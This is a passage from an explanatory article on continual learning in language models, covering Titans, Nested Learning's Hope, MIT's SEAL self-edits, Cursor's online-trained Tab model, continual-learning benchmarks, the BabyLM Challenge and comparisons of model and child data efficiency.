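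The largest Titans models had 760 million parameters. The best of them averaged 52.5% on tests of language and common sense, compared with 48.6% for a standard transformer. One version of Titans found items hidden in 16,000 tokens of text at least 95% of the time. The memory made Titans slightly slower to train than the fastest rival designs. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the results were hard to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

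Both methods change a model's weights, but neither gives it lasting knowledge by itself. Behrouz and colleagues classify this kind of test-time training as learning in context, because the model loses the knowledge once the context is gone. The solvers that train on one ARC puzzle and then restore their original weights also lose what they learned.

### Memories that change at different speeds

*Nested Learning*, also from Google, tries to connect short-term and lasting memory. In a standard transformer, attention takes in every new token, while the weights never change after training. The paper's proposed design, Hope, adds blocks that update at speeds in between. One block might change every 512 tokens and another every 2,048. If the fast block overwrites something, the slow block may still hold it, and Hope can pass knowledge from slow blocks back to fast ones.

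The researchers tested a version of this on Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with little written material online. The models studied one language and then the other, and then translated both into English. An ordinary model that relied on its context did far worse than when it studied only one language. A model with three extra levels of memory did nearly as well as the ordinary model did with one language at a time.

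Learning two languages in sequence is only a short test of continual learning. Hope also uses more memory than some alternatives, and a transformer of similar size was still better at exact recall. In 16,000 tokens of text, the transformer found a long random code 40.8% of the time, compared with 24.8% for Hope. Behrouz and colleagues say they have not solved catastrophic forgetting, and they regard some forgetting as unavoidable because a network with limited capacity must lose old information to make room for new.

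### A model that writes its own lessons

SEAL, a method from MIT, can make lasting changes to a model. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) give a model a passage and ask it to write down what follows from the text. They train the model on these notes, then ask it questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. If a set of notes leads to better answers, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write similar notes in future.

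The table shows the share of questions that a seven-billion-parameter model answered correctly without seeing the passage. In the last column, the model had trained on 200 passages together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's ordinary notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3% | 39.4% |
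| Passage and SEAL's notes | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone did almost nothing, so the notes matter a lot. Learning to write better notes added 7.3 points with one passage but only 2.8 with 200. The test used passages chosen because the model could easily understand them when they were in its context, so in this case the model still uses information much better from its context than from its weights.

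When SEAL learned passages one after another, its answers about earlier ones gradually got worse. The method is also slow. Testing one set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds, and each round of training tried 250 sets, which would take two to three hours one at a time. Every passage also needed questions with known answers. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a model could in principle write any code to change itself, while SEAL lets it choose only training data and settings.

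### Models that already learn from their users

Some deployed models update their weights based on how people use them. Recommendation systems have done so for years. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in September 2025 that it released new versions of its Tab model several times a day. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, and Cursor trains it on whether users accept the suggestions. One new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

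But Tab does a narrow job, and users immediately accept or reject each suggestion. It also learns from all its users, so it doesn't specialize in any one person's project. The weights of the leading general assistants don't appear to change between conversations. ChatGPT's memory feature, for example, gives the model saved facts as text.

Companies have good reasons to be careful about letting a model learn from its users after release. The model could reveal one customer's secrets to another, and users could teach it bad behavior on purpose. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, within a day of its launch because users had taught it to post racist messages.

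### Tests of learning on the job

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether experience helps a system with later problems. In one task, the system answers 40 questions about a database with confusing labels. It should need fewer searches as it learns what the labels mean, but halfway through, the database changes and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong. The benchmark has five other kinds of task, including poker and forecasting disease outbreaks.

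The researchers run each system with and without its earlier experience and calculate how much of the possible improvement it achieves. If a system scores 40% without experience and 55% with it, and the maximum is 100%, it gains 15 of a possible 60 percentage points, or 25%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best gain, 25.4%, with its full history in context, and gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history and 7.8% with a notepad. ACE, a system that builds a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost over three times as much as keeping the full history. Another memory system, Mem0, matched the full history at 20.2%, an exception to the finding that simple context beats special memory systems. Many systems also failed to correct early mistakes despite feedback.

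These tests involve dozens of problems, which favors keeping the full history. Asawa and colleagues also tested no method that changes weights, so their results can't show whether a method like SEAL would do better. Newer models may learn more from notes, since Claude Opus 5.5 improved with practice in Epoch AI's card game.

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tests agents on 120 jobs, each with five levels. An agent must pass one level to reach the next, and its weights stay fixed. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the jobs. These scores don't establish the paper's claim that models have trouble learning from experience. A system that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing each level it reached would pass about 46% of all levels and finish about 24% of the jobs. If the later levels are harder, a steady pass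 rate could even reflect some learning.

*SkillLearnBench* (2026) found that agents kept improving their written skills over several rounds when the feedback came from outside, but not when they judged their own work. Researchers have since built similar tests for other settings. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) has agents in simulated bodies practice two simple tasks before a harder one, and *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) follows agents through a series of machine-learning experiments.

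### A child's words and a model's tokens

People also seem to need far less data than language models to learn a language. In 2017 Jill Gilkerson and colleagues reported, from day-long recordings of American families, that adults say about 12,300 words a day around young children. At that rate, a child hears about 54 million words by age 12. Leading companies rarely say how much text they use, but Alibaba reported in 2025 that its Qwen3 models trained on about 36 trillion tokens. That is roughly 27 trillion words, or 500,000 times as many as the child hears.

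This comparison is unfair to the model in some ways. Qwen3 learned 119 languages and far more facts than any child knows. Children also see what people are talking about and can ask questions. A fairer measure would be how much text a network needs to learn what a child learns about language.

In the BabyLM Challenge, which started in 2023, researchers train the best models they can on at most 10 million or 100 million words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) contrasts these limits with the trillions of words that large models typically use. Alex Warstadt and colleagues reported that the best entries in the first round beat some models trained on trillions of words. The challenge's tests mainly cover grammar and basic understanding. The best design in the second round, in 2024, combined predicting the next word with filling in missing ones. No entry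 that year beat the organizers' own models at learning from text and pictures together.

So a network can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child hears. But according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the first BabyLM texts resembled what children encounter, and the rest included sources such as Wikipedia. Networks are also trained on the same text many times, and the 2024 entries that used more computing power tended to do better. The results are not evidence that 100 million words would be enough to teach a model medicine or programming.

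The challenge has since moved beyond English. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate Chinese competition held this year.

### The head start from evolution

A common reply to the comparison with children is that evolution shaped their brains before they learned anything. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals owe much of their ability to brain wiring that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. On this view, a model's training has to provide what children get from both evolution and experience.

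The head start can't contain much detailed knowledge, however. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes. That is less than 2% of the size of a language model with 27 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. None of it encodes English or algebra, which are too recent for that. Evolution must have supplied mainly a good way of learning and a brain ready to use it, much as Tandon and colleagues' outer training finds weights suited to further updating.

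This is a good reason not to take the factor of 500,000 at face value, but it doesn't eliminate the human advantage. People can learn to program from a few books and some practice, although humans didn't evolve to do it. Researchers want to give machines whatever makes that possible.

### Two kinds of efficiency

A system can need a huge amount of data for its original training and still learn a new task quickly. GPT-6 Astra, for example, learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people usually needed. A small BabyLM network needs little text to train, but it couldn't learn those games at all.

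The main definitions of intelligence mostly emphasize the second kind of efficiency, if they include either. It is central for Chollet and for Goldfeder and colleagues. Chollet counts earlier training against a system only where that training already contains part of the solution. Legg and Hutter's score falls when an agent misses rewards while learning, but it doesn't depend on how the agent got its initial knowledge. Morris and colleagues and OpenAI's charter set no limit on the data a system uses at either stage, though a system that forgot everything it learned would do worse at many jobs.

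None of these definitions rules out a model just because it trained on 36 trillion tokens. The first kind of efficiency still matters in practice because the supply of text is limited. Zweiger and colleagues cite a forecast that leading models will have trained on all public human writing by 2028. Some subjects, such as a rare disease or a machine that went on sale last month, have so little written about them that no company can buy a thousand times more text.
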